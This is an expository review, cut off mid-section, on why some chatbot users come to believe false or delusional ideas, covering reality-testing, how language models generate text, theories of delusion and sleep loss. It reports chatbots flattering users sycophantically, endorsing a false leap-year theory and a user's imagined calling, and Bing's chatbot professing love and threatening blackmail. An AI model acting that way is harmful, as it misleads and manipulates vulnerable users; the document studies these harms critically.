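# Why some chatbot users mistake fiction for fact: reality-testing, belief and delusion

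## What reality-testing is and what a chatbot user has to judge

Most people use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for homework, recipes, code or company, and occasionally believe something untrue in a reply. A much smaller number become convinced, after days or weeks of conversation, that they have made a historic discovery, that the chatbot is conscious, or that someone is watching them. Research on both kinds of error draws on an old psychological idea, reality-testing, which means checking whether a belief or impression matches the world outside one's mind.

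In an invented example, a woman asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and it answers Canberra. She then asks it to continue a fantasy story she has been writing, and it adds a paragraph in which a drowned queen has waited four hundred years for the one person able to hear her. Later she types in an idea she had on the bus, that the spacing of leap years explains stock-market crashes, and the chatbot calls it a breakthrough that economists have overlooked. All three replies appear in the same typeface and the same warm, assured prose. The first is true, and she knew the second was fiction when she asked for it. The third endorses a false claim about the real economy, but she could not learn that from the wording of the reply.

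### Reality-testing, delusion and psychosis

The term reality-testing comes from Sigmund Freud, whose fullest account of it is in a 1915 essay on dreams, according to the encyclopedia entry *Reality Testing*. The US National Library of Medicine's thesaurus of medical terms, in an entry reproduced by the Medical University of South Carolina (MUSC), describes it as an "objective evaluation of the external world" and the ability to tell that world from the inner one. Someone who hears a voice in the hall at night and gets up to see whether anyone is there is testing reality in this sense.

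Healthy people also make mistakes in reality-testing. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* recounts an experiment in which the psychologist Perky showed people dimly lit pictures of objects while they were describing those objects, and they mistook the pictures for their own imagination. The psychologist Bentall has pointed out that such mistakes are possible because perceptions don't come labelled as real or imaginary, so people have to infer which they are from the information they have. *Pathologies of hyperfamiliarity in dreams, delusions and déjà vu* discusses his remark and objects that the concept of reality-testing is loose, since it is far from clear that the mind has any system specialised for it. That objection has less force for chatbot users, whose checking is mostly visible behaviour, such as looking something up or asking someone. This kind of checking is grounding, which means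 testing a belief against evidence or people outside the conversation that produced it.

A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps despite contrary evidence. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* (Bortolotti and Miyazono, 2015) quotes the definition in the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. Under that definition, the belief rests on a wrong inference about external reality, and the person holds it firmly even though almost everyone else believes otherwise and there is "incontrovertible and obvious proof" against it. The definition excludes beliefs that the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accepts, such as articles of religious faith. One of the paper's examples is a woman with erotomania, the delusion that someone, usually a stranger, is in love with you. The man told her on the telephone that he did not love her and could barely remember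 who she was, but she still believed that he meant to propose.

Clinicians find the definition useful, but its boundaries are imprecise. *Construct representation and definitions in psychopathology* divides the previous manual's very similar definition into falsity, conviction and incorrigibility (the failure to yield to proof), and treats each as open to exceptions. For example, a person who is certain that the authorities are watching them, and who sees evidence of it in every trivial detail, may happen to be right. Bortolotti and Miyazono add that a patient's conviction can rise and fall with experience, reflection or challenge from others.

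Psychosis is a wider loss of contact with reality that involves delusions, hallucinations or disordered thought. *Do delusions have and give meaning?* includes one person's memory of hearing low voices, like a radio between stations, while driving home from work. The person also felt that colleagues could read their thoughts. The voices were hallucinations, and the belief about the colleagues was a delusion. Distorted perception alone does not make someone psychotic. *Introspective inference counteracts perceptual distortion* explains that it also occurs in other conditions and in some people with no disorder, and that the classic mark of illnesses such as schizophrenia is the inability to question whether the distorted perception is real.

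Delusion-like beliefs resemble delusions but fall below the threshold for diagnosis, and people hold them less firmly or with less harm. *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience* describes instruments for measuring both. In one, participants sum up a delusion in a sentence, for instance that a neighbour is monitoring them through cameras in their home. Another, the Peters Delusion Inventory, is a 21-item questionnaire for the general population. One item is whether magazines or television ever seem to carry things meant especially for the respondent. For every "yes", respondents also rate how distressing the belief is, how much it preoccupies them and how convinced they are. *The neurobiology of schizotypy* quotes the inventory's author on the reasoning behind this: "It is not what you believe but how you believe it". According to that paper,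 distress separates harmless odd beliefs from clinical delusions better than the number of odd beliefs does.

### How a chatbot produces its text

At the core of a chatbot is a large language model, which estimates what is likely to come next in a text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes this as estimating what would follow, supposing that the text came from the same source as the vast public writing on the internet. The model works in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For a text of *n* tokens, it computes P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. The program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation. If a user asks for the capital of France, "Paris" is a very likely continuation because the training text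 contains that fact many times in settings where accuracy mattered.

To produce a conversation, the developer starts the text with a passage, hidden from the user, that describes a helpful assistant and may include sample dialogue. The user's message follows, and the model continues with what such an assistant would plausibly write. At the next turn, the input contains the hidden passage, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. Each reply therefore depends on the whole conversation, including parts that the user regards as finished. For example, when the woman brings up leap years, the input still includes the earlier text about the drowned queen.

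Even a trivial cue in a prompt can affect a chatbot's output. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) cites an example from Gonen and colleagues, who gave OpenAI's model GPT-4o the words "He likes yellow. He works as a" and got the continuation "school bus driver". The mention of yellow was enough to steer the answer towards a yellow bus, even though liking yellow is almost no evidence of what job a man does.

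Developers then train the model further on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate sample replies, and the developer adjusts the model to make replies like the highly rated ones more probable. Shanahan and colleagues mention the method as a way to suppress toxic and unsafe output. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) stresses that developers also use it to maximise how helpful and satisfying the replies seem. Raters will presumably mark down errors they notice, but they may rate an agreeable falsehood very highly if they don't realise it is false.

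### Where false output, sycophancy and role-play come from

Chatbots can produce false output, meaning untrue statements presented as fact, because they predict likely text. (Engineers often call this "hallucination", a word better kept for the human symptom.) Likely text is often true, which is why chatbots are useful, but it can also be false. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the football World Cup in 2022 and which has no access to websites or the date. Asked for the reigning champions, it names France, the winners in 2018, as a well-informed person would have done that year.

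They distinguish this stale answer from plain invention, and suggest generating the reply several times to tell the two apart. An invented answer tends to change its meaning between attempts, while an error stored in the model comes back much the same. But an answer that never varies may still be wrong, and a user who reads a single reply can't see whether it varies.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Olisaeloka and colleagues attribute it to the tuning for user satisfaction, and note that false output makes it worse, because the program can confidently make up support for whatever the user already thinks. The leap-year reply would be an example of both sycophancy and fabrication. Prediction may contribute even without the ratings, because in many written exchanges an excited message about a discovery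 gets an excited reply.

Shanahan and colleagues explain a chatbot's role-play as the model continuing the part implied by the text so far. The hidden passage describes the assistant only briefly, and the conversation can add to that description or override it, so a user may "deliberately or unwittingly" draw the program into a different part. The novels and screenplays in the training text contain many parts, such as the rejected lover and the machine that turns on humans to save itself. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot professed love to a user and threatened blackmail, which Shanahan and colleagues interpret as role-play. They compare the program to an improvising performer who settles into a character as the scene goes on.

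They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and keeps to it, but a chatbot without a hidden place to record a choice doesn't pick one. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and when the guesser gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the guesser regenerates that final reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, someone who spends an evening questioning a chatbot about its secret self may get answers that grow more detailed and remain consistent. This feels like uncovering something, even though there may have been nothing to uncover.

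Shanahan and colleagues apply this account only to base models, which have not had the later training on ratings, and say it is "unclear" how that training affects the account. Nearly all commercial chatbots have had such training. Role-play therefore fits much of what users report, but it is less certain that it explains how current chatbots work internally.

All of these products use the same procedure to generate the capital city, the queen and the breakthrough. Readers can recognize a novel by its cover and a newspaper by its masthead, but a chat window looks the same whatever it contains. The fictional frame, the shared understanding that the text is a story and not a claim about the world, depends largely on the user remembering that they asked for a story. A chatbot can add a note that a passage is fiction or that a claim is uncertain. These notes are often helpful, but they are generated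 in the same way as everything else and can be missing or wrong.

### Mistakes about the world, the chatbot and oneself

Users can be wrong about the world, as with a wrong date in a school essay or the leap-year theory. In principle, grounding works for both, because users can consult a reference book or an economist outside the chat.

Users can also be wrong about the chatbot itself, believing that it is conscious, loves them or has secret knowledge. Such beliefs start with anthropomorphism, which means attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. *Speaking to no one* describes how these beliefs may then survive contrary evidence. The replies are worded as if they came from someone who remembers, understands and is present, but there is no such person. Most users live with this discrepancy, but some resolve it by deciding that the partner in the machine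 is constrained or suppressed. A flat denial from the chatbot then looks to them like censorship. Philosophers still debate machine consciousness, but asking a chatbot about itself is a poor check, because its answers come from the same prediction of likely text as its other replies.

Finally, users can be wrong about themselves, believing that they are geniuses or have been chosen. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, retells a *New York Times* report on Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who asked ChatGPT about the theory that reality is a simulation. It allegedly told him he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake them from within, and he spent up to 16 hours a day talking to it before he realised that something was wrong. A user can't check a claim like this in a reference book. Friends can object, but someone who believes they have a special calling may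 already expect not to be understood.

In the reported cases, these errors occur together. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a man who began by using ChatGPT for his son's school assignment and within three weeks became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. He had no earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but he became paranoid and stopped sleeping properly. His belief was partly about mathematics, which an expert could have checked, and partly about himself as a great discoverer.

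### "AI psychosis", and a difference of degree or of kind

Before any such cases had been verified, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard raised the possibility of them in an August 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. He wrote it because of a "gut feeling" he had after trying chatbots himself, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots and risk of delusions*. As Dolan summarises the argument, talking to something that seems alive while knowing it is a machine produces cognitive dissonance, the strain of holding conflicting ideas, which might trigger psychosis in people already prone to it, particularly if the chatbot confirms far-fetched ideas. Østergaard's invented examples included a user who believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot and another who believes they have devised a plan with ChatGPT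 that will save the planet. By August 2025, when he published a second editorial on the subject, users and relatives were writing to him with similar stories. He told his university that he was "quite certain" of a causal link, but that his opinion was uninteresting until somebody tested it.

The press calls these cases "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. Olisaeloka and colleagues use the term provisionally, and note that hallucinations and disordered thought appear in accounts far less often than delusions, which makes "psychosis" a doubtful fit. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions*, also use it only as a descriptive label. "AI-associated delusion" is a more careful term for a delusion that arose, grew or took its content during sustained chatbot use. It does not imply that the chatbot caused the delusion.

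Researchers have not settled how such a delusion relates to ordinary overtrust, the habit of believing a confident answer without checking it. Augustin and colleagues treat AI-associated delusions as distinct from the overtrust that comes from seeing a chatbot as human. Kiran and Chaudhury (2009) drew a similar line in *Understanding delusions*, separating delusions from overvalued ideas, which are unreasonable beliefs about which the person keeps at least some doubt, though they admit the two can be hard to tell apart. Bortolotti and Miyazono are less inclined to draw such a line, pointing out that prejudiced and superstitious beliefs, and people's beliefs about their own talents, also resist evidence. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes clinical observations of a minority of users who drift, over days or weeks, towards highly questionable convictions, outright delusions or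 a suicidal crisis. It also describes another group who report "spiritual awakening" experiences, which do not count as mental illness but can badly unsettle the people who have them. The gradual drift suggests that delusion and overtrust differ in degree, but an illness with a separate cause can also come on gradually.

Delusion may be an extreme form of everyday overtrust, or it may need a cause of its own. If the difference is only one of degree, then whatever leads a healthy volunteer to accept a wrong answer should, when it is stronger and lasts for more hours, help to explain the man with the formula. If delusion also requires something else, such as an existing vulnerability to psychosis or a long run of sleepless nights, then experiments on ordinary trust would explain much less about people who lose contact with reality.

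## How delusions form: theories and laboratory findings

Most research on how delusions form draws on one of four theories. All four predate chatbots, and the evidence for them comes mainly from people with schizophrenia or brain injuries. The theories differ on whether a delusion requires some fault that is absent from ordinary mistakes, so they make different predictions about which chatbot users could become deluded.

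### Aberrant salience

Salience is the quality that makes something grab a person's attention and seem to matter, as the smell of smoke does. In *Psychosis as a State of Aberrant Salience*, Kapur (2003) proposed that psychosis begins when normally neutral things, such as the pattern on a bus seat, become salient for no good reason.

Kapur's explanation centres on dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. Normally the brain releases it in response to events associated with reward or punishment, which makes those events feel worth pursuing or avoiding. In people who are becoming psychotic, he argues, the release no longer depends on events, so whatever they are looking at or thinking about feels important. One patient recalled being "fascinated by the little insignificant things around me". Everyone has passing moments like this, but in people becoming psychotic they go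 on for days or even years. Puzzled and anxious, the person looks for an explanation. The delusion is the explanation they arrive at, and it brings relief. After that they see confirmation everywhere, for example in strangers' glances or a newsreader's lapel pin.

Much of the evidence comes from drugs and brain scans. Amphetamine, which releases dopamine, rarely makes a healthy person psychotic after one dose but can do so after long use. Scans show that patients with schizophrenia make and release more dopamine while they are psychotic. Antipsychotic drugs block dopamine receptors within days, but patients improve over weeks. One of the first things they report is that the belief bothers them less, though they still think it is true. Kapur takes this to mean that the drug removes the feeling of importance and the patient then has to work through the belief. A letter in reply, *On Biology,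 Phenomenology, and Pharmacology in Schizophrenia*, objected that strong dopamine blockade does little for up to 30% of patients, and that clozapine, the most effective of the drugs, blocks the main receptor only modestly.

Laboratory tests of salience itself have given mixed results. In *Are persistent delusions in schizophrenia associated with aberrant salience?*, Abboud, Roiser and colleagues (2016) used a game in which participants earn money by responding quickly to a black square. Just before the square appears, they see a red or blue picture of an animal or a household object. One feature, for example colour, predicts whether money is available (87.5% of the time for blue and 12.5% for red). The other predicts nothing, and a participant who treats it as informative is showing aberrant salience. In earlier work with this game, people at high risk of psychosis scored 0.93 standard deviations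 higher than healthy volunteers, a large difference. But the 18 patients Abboud and colleagues tested, whose delusions had lasted despite treatment, rated the useless feature as no more informative than 31 healthy volunteers did. The patients' response times showed some aberrant salience in the first half of the game, but no more than the volunteers' in the second.

Salience may matter more while a delusion is forming than after it has settled. The patients' medication could also have suppressed aberrant salience, and with so few participants the study could reliably detect only a large difference. The game itself may not measure aberrant salience well. In *S70. ABERRANT SALIENCE*, Neumann and Linscott (2018) gave 93 people both the game and a questionnaire. Those with schizophrenia reported the most aberrant salience on the questionnaire, but their response times in the game did not distinguish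 them from people with no disorder. *The association between aberrant salience and psychotic experiences in general population twins* reports that, among people below the threshold for illness, two studies linked aberrant salience to psychotic experiences and two similar studies did not.

If Kapur is right, a deluded chatbot user should have had the charged feeling before the chatbot explained it. Such a user might bring the chatbot one coincidence after another, and it could find a meaning in each. Augustin and colleagues mention a user who asked a chatbot to check a restaurant receipt for hidden messages and was told "Great eye". The theory also implies that closing the chat would not end the state, because the dopamine release does not depend on the chat. It gives no reason to expect flattery alone to cause delusions in a person with normal dopamine release. Researchers could test whether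 the feeling came before the chatbot's explanation by asking users when it began, but most would have to answer from memory. Kapur admits the same weakness in patients' accounts of how their psychosis started.

### Prediction error

A prediction error is the difference between what someone expected and what happened. In *Delusions and prediction error*, Corlett and Fletcher (2015) set out a theory they developed with the psychologist Chris Frith and others. They describe the brain as continually predicting its own input. When a prediction fails, the error prompts the person to revise their beliefs. If error signals occur when nothing surprising has happened, the person learns connections that do not exist. *Cognition-Emotion Dysinteraction in Schizophrenia* explains that these stray errors would also draw attention to trivial events, so they could underlie Kapur's aberrant salience.

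Experimenters study this with a task in which the participant plays an allergist. A patient eats apples and has a reaction. Later the patient eats apples and bananas together and has the same reaction. Since apples already explain it, most participants learn little about bananas, an effect called blocking. A standard equation for this kind of learning, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, is

ΔV = α(λ − V)

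Here V is how strongly the foods on the plate already predict a reaction, λ is the outcome (1 for a reaction), α is the learning rate, and ΔV is the change in the participant's belief about each food present. By the time bananas appear, V is already 1, so the error is 0 and the participant's beliefs don't change. If the brain instead registers a false error of 0.5 and α is 0.2, bananas gain 0.1 at that meal, and after a few more such meals the participant suspects them too.

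Corlett and Fletcher reanalysed results from healthy people, some of whom believed in things like telekinesis or alien abduction. The more these participants had learned about the redundant food, the higher they scored for magical thinking, with a correlation of 0.5. But there were only 17 participants, so the usual formula gives a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 0.03 to 0.8.

Rossi-Goldthorpe, Silverstein and colleagues (2024), in *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents*, ran a similar task with 452 people, 181 of them at high risk of psychosis. Participants with strong conviction in odd beliefs other than paranoia learned too much about the redundant food, by 0.33 standard deviations, but otherwise learned normally. Very paranoid participants also learned too much about it, but learned poorly about the other foods. In a second game,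 participants chose between three decks of cards, and the best deck changed without warning. The paranoid participants were more likely to abandon a deck that had just paid out. A single faulty error signal doesn't easily explain both patterns. Results in the card game varied with how paranoid people were, and being at high risk made no difference by itself. That favours a difference of degree, although the effects are small.

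Griffiths and colleagues objected that the brain scans showed activity in a region of the prefrontal cortex without a matching change in behaviour, and that activity there need not mean a prediction error. Corlett and Fletcher replied that they had seen the same activity in tasks where they controlled how surprising the outcome was, but conceded that no single comparison settles the matter. The evidence on expectations is also mixed. *Neural Correlates of Aberrant Salience and Source Monitoring in Schizophrenia* reports findings that link psychotic symptoms to expectations that are too weak and others that link them to expectations that are too strong, and a theory that can accommodate both is hard to refute.

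Corlett and Fletcher also try to explain why delusions persist. They cite an experiment in which reminding crabs of something they had learned, without clearly disproving it, strengthened the memory. They suggest that stray errors strengthen a delusion in the same way, by repeatedly reactivating it. If so, a user who returns to a theory every evening would become more attached to it unless a reply plainly contradicted it. A polite remark that the idea is fascinating but needs more evidence might act as a reminder and strengthen the belief.

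### The two-factor theory and the Capgras delusion

In the Capgras delusion, a person believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often a spouse. It is rare, but it has shaped much of the theory of delusions because researchers have a fairly good idea of how it starts.

People normally sweat slightly more when they see a familiar face than when they see a stranger's, which electrodes on the skin can measure. *Levels and kinds of explanation* describes patients with prosopagnosia, who cannot say whose face they are looking at, although some still have this bodily response. The psychologists Ellis and Young proposed that Capgras patients have the opposite problem: they recognise the face but lack the feeling of familiarity. *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series* recounts how Ellis and his colleagues later confirmed the prediction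 that these patients would lack the bodily response. A man with this problem sees someone who looks exactly like his wife but does not feel that he knows her, and the idea that she is an impostor would explain why.

The psychologists Max Coltheart and Robyn Langdon and the philosopher Martin Davies argue that the missing feeling is not enough to cause a delusion. Some patients have abnormal experiences of this kind without becoming delusional, according to *The Generative Adversarial Brain*. *Can delusions be understood linguistically?* makes a similar point about people who feel an amputated limb or hear constant ringing but know that the limb is gone and nothing is ringing. So there must be a second factor, which Coltheart and his colleagues think is damage to a system that quickly checks whether new beliefs fit what the person already knows.

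Such a check has to consider both how well each explanation fits the feeling and how likely it was beforehand. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the lack of feeling is 1,000 times more likely if the wife is an impostor than if she is herself, but the odds of anyone's wife being swapped for an exact double are one in a million. Multiplying the two gives odds of one in a thousand, so the husband should still conclude that she is his wife. If he considers only how well each explanation fits his feeling, he will conclude that she is an impostor. The psychologist Ryan McKay suggested that the second factor is a bias towards explanations that fit the experience, with too little weight given to how likely they were beforehand. If patients simply cannot take in evidence against their belief, he noted, it is odd that they had no trouble taking in the strange feeling that started it.

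Other theorists deny that there is a second factor. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* treats the two-factor view as probably the orthodox one, but its co-author Sullivan-Bissett has argued elsewhere that the evidence does not require a second factor and that abnormal experience should be the default explanation. The main obstacle for this view is that some patients have the experience without the delusion. A one-factor theorist can reply that people with normal reasoning vary widely in what they will believe, and that this variation would be enough to explain why some patients accept the impostor story. Corlett and Fletcher reject the division between the two factors because they think perception is already a form of inference, so there is no clear line between a strange experience and a faulty judgement about it. Bortolotti and Miyazono believe that the two-factor and prediction-error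 theories can be combined.

The one-factor and two-factor theories differ on which chatbot users could become deluded. For these users, the strange input is a series of messages, such as weeks of assurances from a seemingly expert chatbot that a formula is revolutionary. The two-factor theory was developed to explain delusions that begin with abnormal perceptions, so it is a stretch to count such messages as the first factor. If they do count, the theory predicts that nearly all users who receive them will eventually notice that the claim doesn't fit what they know, and that only those whose belief checking is impaired will become deluded. On the one-factor theory, a person with ordinary reasoning could become deluded if the evidence were strange and persistent enough.

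### Anxiety and the search for an explanation

The psychologists Philippa Garety and Daniel Freeman give emotion a larger role. In their model, as *A cognitive account of belief* summarises it, a person who is vulnerable for genetic, psychological or social reasons comes under stress. The person has an odd experience, such as an intrusive thought or an action that feels involuntary, and wants to know what caused it. Anxiety and an existing belief that the world is hostile each bring threatening explanations to mind. If the person also tends to decide quickly, they may accept the first explanation that fits, for instance that someone is out to harm them.

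The best evidence that worry helps to sustain persecutory delusions comes from treatment. Bokhari, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, note that therapies that reduce worry also reduce these delusions. Evidence that anxiety comes before psychosis is weaker. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, cite findings that anxiety, depression and irritability usually precede the first psychotic symptoms by two to four weeks. These could be causes of the illness or early signs of it.

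Freeman and Garety match the content of delusions to mood. Anxiety goes with beliefs about being watched or harmed, and elation with beliefs about one's own greatness. Under their model, an anxious user who asks a chatbot whether a parked van is suspicious should drift towards beliefs about persecution, and an elated user towards belief in a great discovery. Tong and colleagues hypothesise that agreeable replies would reflect and amplify the user's emotion, but they rely heavily on press reports. The model explains the user who feels watched better than the one who believes in a discovery, because it is mainly a theory of persecutory delusions, and someone excited about an idea may have had no odd experience that needed explaining.

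Garety and colleagues also thought that isolation keeps such beliefs going, because a lonely person hears fewer ordinary explanations.

### Jumping to conclusions and the beads task

Many studies have examined the tendency to decide quickly, most of them using the same task. The experimenter shows the participant two jars, one with 85 red beads and 15 blue, the other with 15 red and 85 blue. The experimenter then hides the jars and shows beads one at a time, supposedly drawn from one jar but actually in an order fixed in advance. Participants can see as many beads as they like before saying which jar they come from. Researchers describe participants who decide after one or two beads as jumping to conclusions.

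How hasty that is depends on the jars. Assume that either jar was equally likely at the start and that each bead goes back before the next draw. After two red beads, the probability that they came from the mostly red jar is

0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.7225 ÷ 0.745 ≈ 97%

With jars of 60 and 40, the same two beads give much less:

0.60² ÷ (0.60² + 0.40²) = 0.36 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 69%

Two red beads in a row from the 85:15 jars give about as much confidence as nine in a row from the 60:40 jars. Deciding after two beads in the easier 85:15 version is therefore a good bet, even though researchers count it as extreme.

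*Psychosis, Delusions and the "Jumping to Conclusions" Reasoning Bias* (Dudley, Taylor et al., 2015) combined 55 studies, using results from the 85:15 version of the beads task where possible. On average, people with psychosis asked for 1.4 fewer beads than healthy people, a difference of about half a standard deviation. About 48% of people with psychosis decided after one or two beads, compared with 29% of healthy participants. The bias seems to be linked to psychosis rather than to mental illness in general, since people with other psychiatric problems behaved much more like the healthy group.

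The bias's link to delusions in particular is less clear. Among people with psychosis, those who were currently deluded asked for only 0.6 fewer beads than those who were not, and the number of beads was hardly related to how severe the delusions were (a correlation of about −0.1, which could be chance). Dudley and colleagues conclude that hasty decisions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a delusion. Nearly all the studies in their main comparison were too small to detect even a medium-sized difference reliably, and very few kept the experimenters from knowing who was a patient.

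The gap between patients and healthy people was larger in studies that included practice or several rounds. If patients were simply misunderstanding the instructions, as some critics suspect, the gap should have been smaller in those studies. Memory may be involved too, because people who jump to conclusions tend to have poorer working memory, according to *Advances in understanding and treating persecutory delusions*. The same review reports that making patients more or less anxious does not seem to change how many beads they ask for, which counts against the idea that anxiety contributes to delusions by making people hasty.

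Results from the general population are weaker still. *Jumping to Conclusions About the Beads Task?* (2015) found a correlation of −0.10 between delusion-like beliefs and the number of beads requested. *Jumping to conclusions and delusional ideation* (2025) pooled 42 studies with 7,604 participants and found no meaningful relationship, although people with current delusions were still hastier than the general population. It attributes this result either to the bias being unrelated to such beliefs or to tests that measure one or both of them badly. These findings give little reason to think that a hasty but healthy user is developing a delusion.

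For someone with the bias, one or two enthusiastic replies might be enough to settle a question. Users who wait for more replies can also be misled. The calculation in the beads task works because each draw is new evidence, but a chatbot's tenth reply depends on the previous nine and on everything the user has typed, so ten agreeing replies may be worth little more than the first.

### Keeping a belief and forgetting where it came from

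Forming a belief too quickly would do little harm if people dropped it when they learned more. Psychologists usually test whether they do by giving participants a short story one sentence at a time. The first sentence suggests an obvious interpretation, later sentences rule it out, and participants re-rate the possible interpretations after each sentence. Someone who keeps rating the obvious interpretation highly shows a bias against disconfirmatory evidence.

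*Association of the jumping to conclusions and evidence integration biases with delusions* (Mclean, Mattiske and Balzan, 2017) combined eight studies of evidence integration bias with 35 studies of jumping to conclusions. People with schizophrenia who were currently deluded showed both biases more strongly than those who were not. Patients without current delusions jumped to conclusions no more than healthy people did. The authors think the biases may make delusions worse, but because the studies compared different groups at a single point in time, delusions could equally cause the biases.

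*Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics* reports that inflexibility has a medium to large association with how convinced people are of their delusions, but only a small one with how distressed they are. The link with conviction is partly circular, because some studies measured inflexibility by asking patients about the delusion itself, and a patient who will not consider being wrong about it scores as both inflexible and convinced. The evidence on healthy people was too poor for the review to draw a conclusion. If inflexibility affects chatbot users in the same way, a correction late in a conversation should help less than the same correction at the start, even if it is clearly worded.

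People can also be mistaken about where an idea came from. In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye used the term reality monitoring for the way people decide whether they are remembering something that happened or something they imagined. In their account, memories of real events usually contain more sights, sounds and details of time and place, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the effort of thinking them up. Because people rely on these differences, they can mistake something they imagined for a real event if they imagined it vividly or with little effort.

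Johnson and Raye's work on memory suggests a particular risk with chatbots. A user types a vague hunch, and the chatbot returns four polished paragraphs with examples. Because the user did none of the writing, the idea may later feel like something they read about rather than something they started. The woman with the leap-year theory could honestly remember having come across it somewhere. This prediction would be fairly easy to test by asking people a week later which ideas in a conversation had been theirs.

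People with delusions also tend to see intentions where there are none. Augustin and colleagues call this overmentalizing and cite brain-imaging studies of paranoia in which the processes that detect intentions appear overactive. A user with this tendency might take a delayed or garbled reply as a sign that the chatbot is frightened or that someone is interfering with it. Chatbots write in the first person and ask about the user's day, which encourages healthy people to see intentions too. The tendency would therefore be harder to spot in a chatbot user than in someone who sees intentions in traffic lights.

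### Sleep loss

The man with the mathematical formula had stopped sleeping properly, and sleep loss is one of the few suspected causes of psychotic experiences that researchers can manipulate directly. In a 2018 experiment by Sarah Reeve, Daniel Freeman and colleagues, 68 volunteers slept only four hours a night for three nights. They were more paranoid, had more hallucination-like experiences and thought less clearly than after a period of normal sleep. In a 2017 trial with 3,755 students at 26 British universities, Freeman and colleagues found that online therapy for insomnia improved sleep considerably and also reduced paranoia and hallucinations, though only by about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation.

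Together these findings make a good case that poor sleep contributes to such experiences, but the experiences were mild, and the volunteers did not develop delusions. Short sleep did not make the volunteers in Reeve's experiment more grandiose. For a user who stays up until four with a chatbot, sleep loss is therefore a better explanation for feeling watched than for feeling like a genius. Mania makes people both sleep little and feel grand, so a sleepless user with a world-changing theory may already be ill.

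### Machines in delusions

Kapur remarks that a patient in Toronto is likely to blame the Royal Canadian Mounted Police for experiences that a patient elsewhere would blame on a shaman. Psychiatrists call this the pathoplastic effect of culture, meaning that culture shapes the content of a delusion without causing the illness. Technology has supplied some of this content for at least two centuries.

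Bokhari and colleagues begin with James Tilly Matthews, whose case John Haslam published in 1810. Matthews believed people were controlling him with an "air loom" that used magnetically charged gases. In 1919 the Austrian psychoanalyst Victor Tausk described patients who thought an "influencing machine" was producing their thoughts, movements and bodily sensations. The patients described machines that used the most advanced technology of the time, but could never quite explain how they worked. Slovenian hospital records from 1881 to 2000 show more delusions of outside influence and control after radio and television arrived. A case involving the internet appeared in the late 1990s.

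In an American clinic that treated people with psychosis between 2016 and 2024, 104 of the 201 patients with delusions had delusions about technology, often about hacked phones or messages hidden in social media. The odds that a patient's delusions involved technology rose by about 15% a year, which would roughly triple them over the period, although the data are also compatible with almost no rise.

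Some patients with delusions about the internet had never used it, so a chatbot's appearance in a delusion is weak evidence that the chatbot helped cause it. A person who says that ChatGPT is spying on them might have said the same about the radio in 1930. All four theories are consistent with this because each lets the person's circumstances determine what the delusion is about. But a chatbot replies to its user, unlike the air loom in Matthews's delusion. Augustin and colleagues propose, as a working hypothesis, that there may now be a shift from delusions about a technology to delusions that people build in conversation with it.

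### Whether models of schizophrenia fit healthy users

Kapur limits his theory to psychosis in schizophrenia, though he thinks it may extend to mania. He says it explains how symptoms arise once dopamine is disrupted, but not what disrupts it. The beads studies that Dudley and colleagues combined excluded patients whose psychosis came with a mood disorder such as mania. A user who has never been mentally ill and becomes convinced of a discovery after three weeks of talking to a chatbot may fall outside both the theory and the studies.

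Augustin and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They think the reasoning biases found in psychosis are most relevant when a chatbot worsens an existing illness. In people who were healthy beforehand, they suggest, delusions may have more to do with confirmation bias (favoring evidence that supports what one already thinks), overvalued ideas and susceptibility to social influence. Some evidence points the other way. The learning differences that Rossi-Goldthorpe and colleagues measured were associated with people's beliefs and appeared in participants who were not psychotic, and the volunteers who lost sleep were healthy. But these effects were small, and no one in those experiments became deluded. If nearly everyone has the weaknesses that matter, a theory of AI-associated delusion also has to explain why so few users develop one.

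## How other people keep beliefs in check, and what isolation changes

The theories in the previous section place the cause of a delusion in one person's brain or reasoning. But in daily life, people do much of their reality-testing with others. Someone who hears a faint ringing asks others in the room if they hear it too, and someone with a business idea tries it out on a friend. A user who takes every idea to a chatbot also gets an answer, but the chatbot is not another person in the room who could have heard the ringing.

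### Epistemic vigilance

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people have mental mechanisms that guard against being misinformed by others. They compare listeners' trust in speakers to the trust between people walking through a crowd. Walkers trust each other not to collide, but they still keep some watch on everyone's path and pay closer attention when somebody lurches.

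Part of this vigilance is judging whether a source knows the subject and means well. Judging both afresh for every topic takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression, which they form quickly. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov, ratings of a stranger's trustworthiness made after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. People also compare the claim itself with what they already believe. If a trusted source contradicts a firm belief, they have to become less confident in either the source or the belief.

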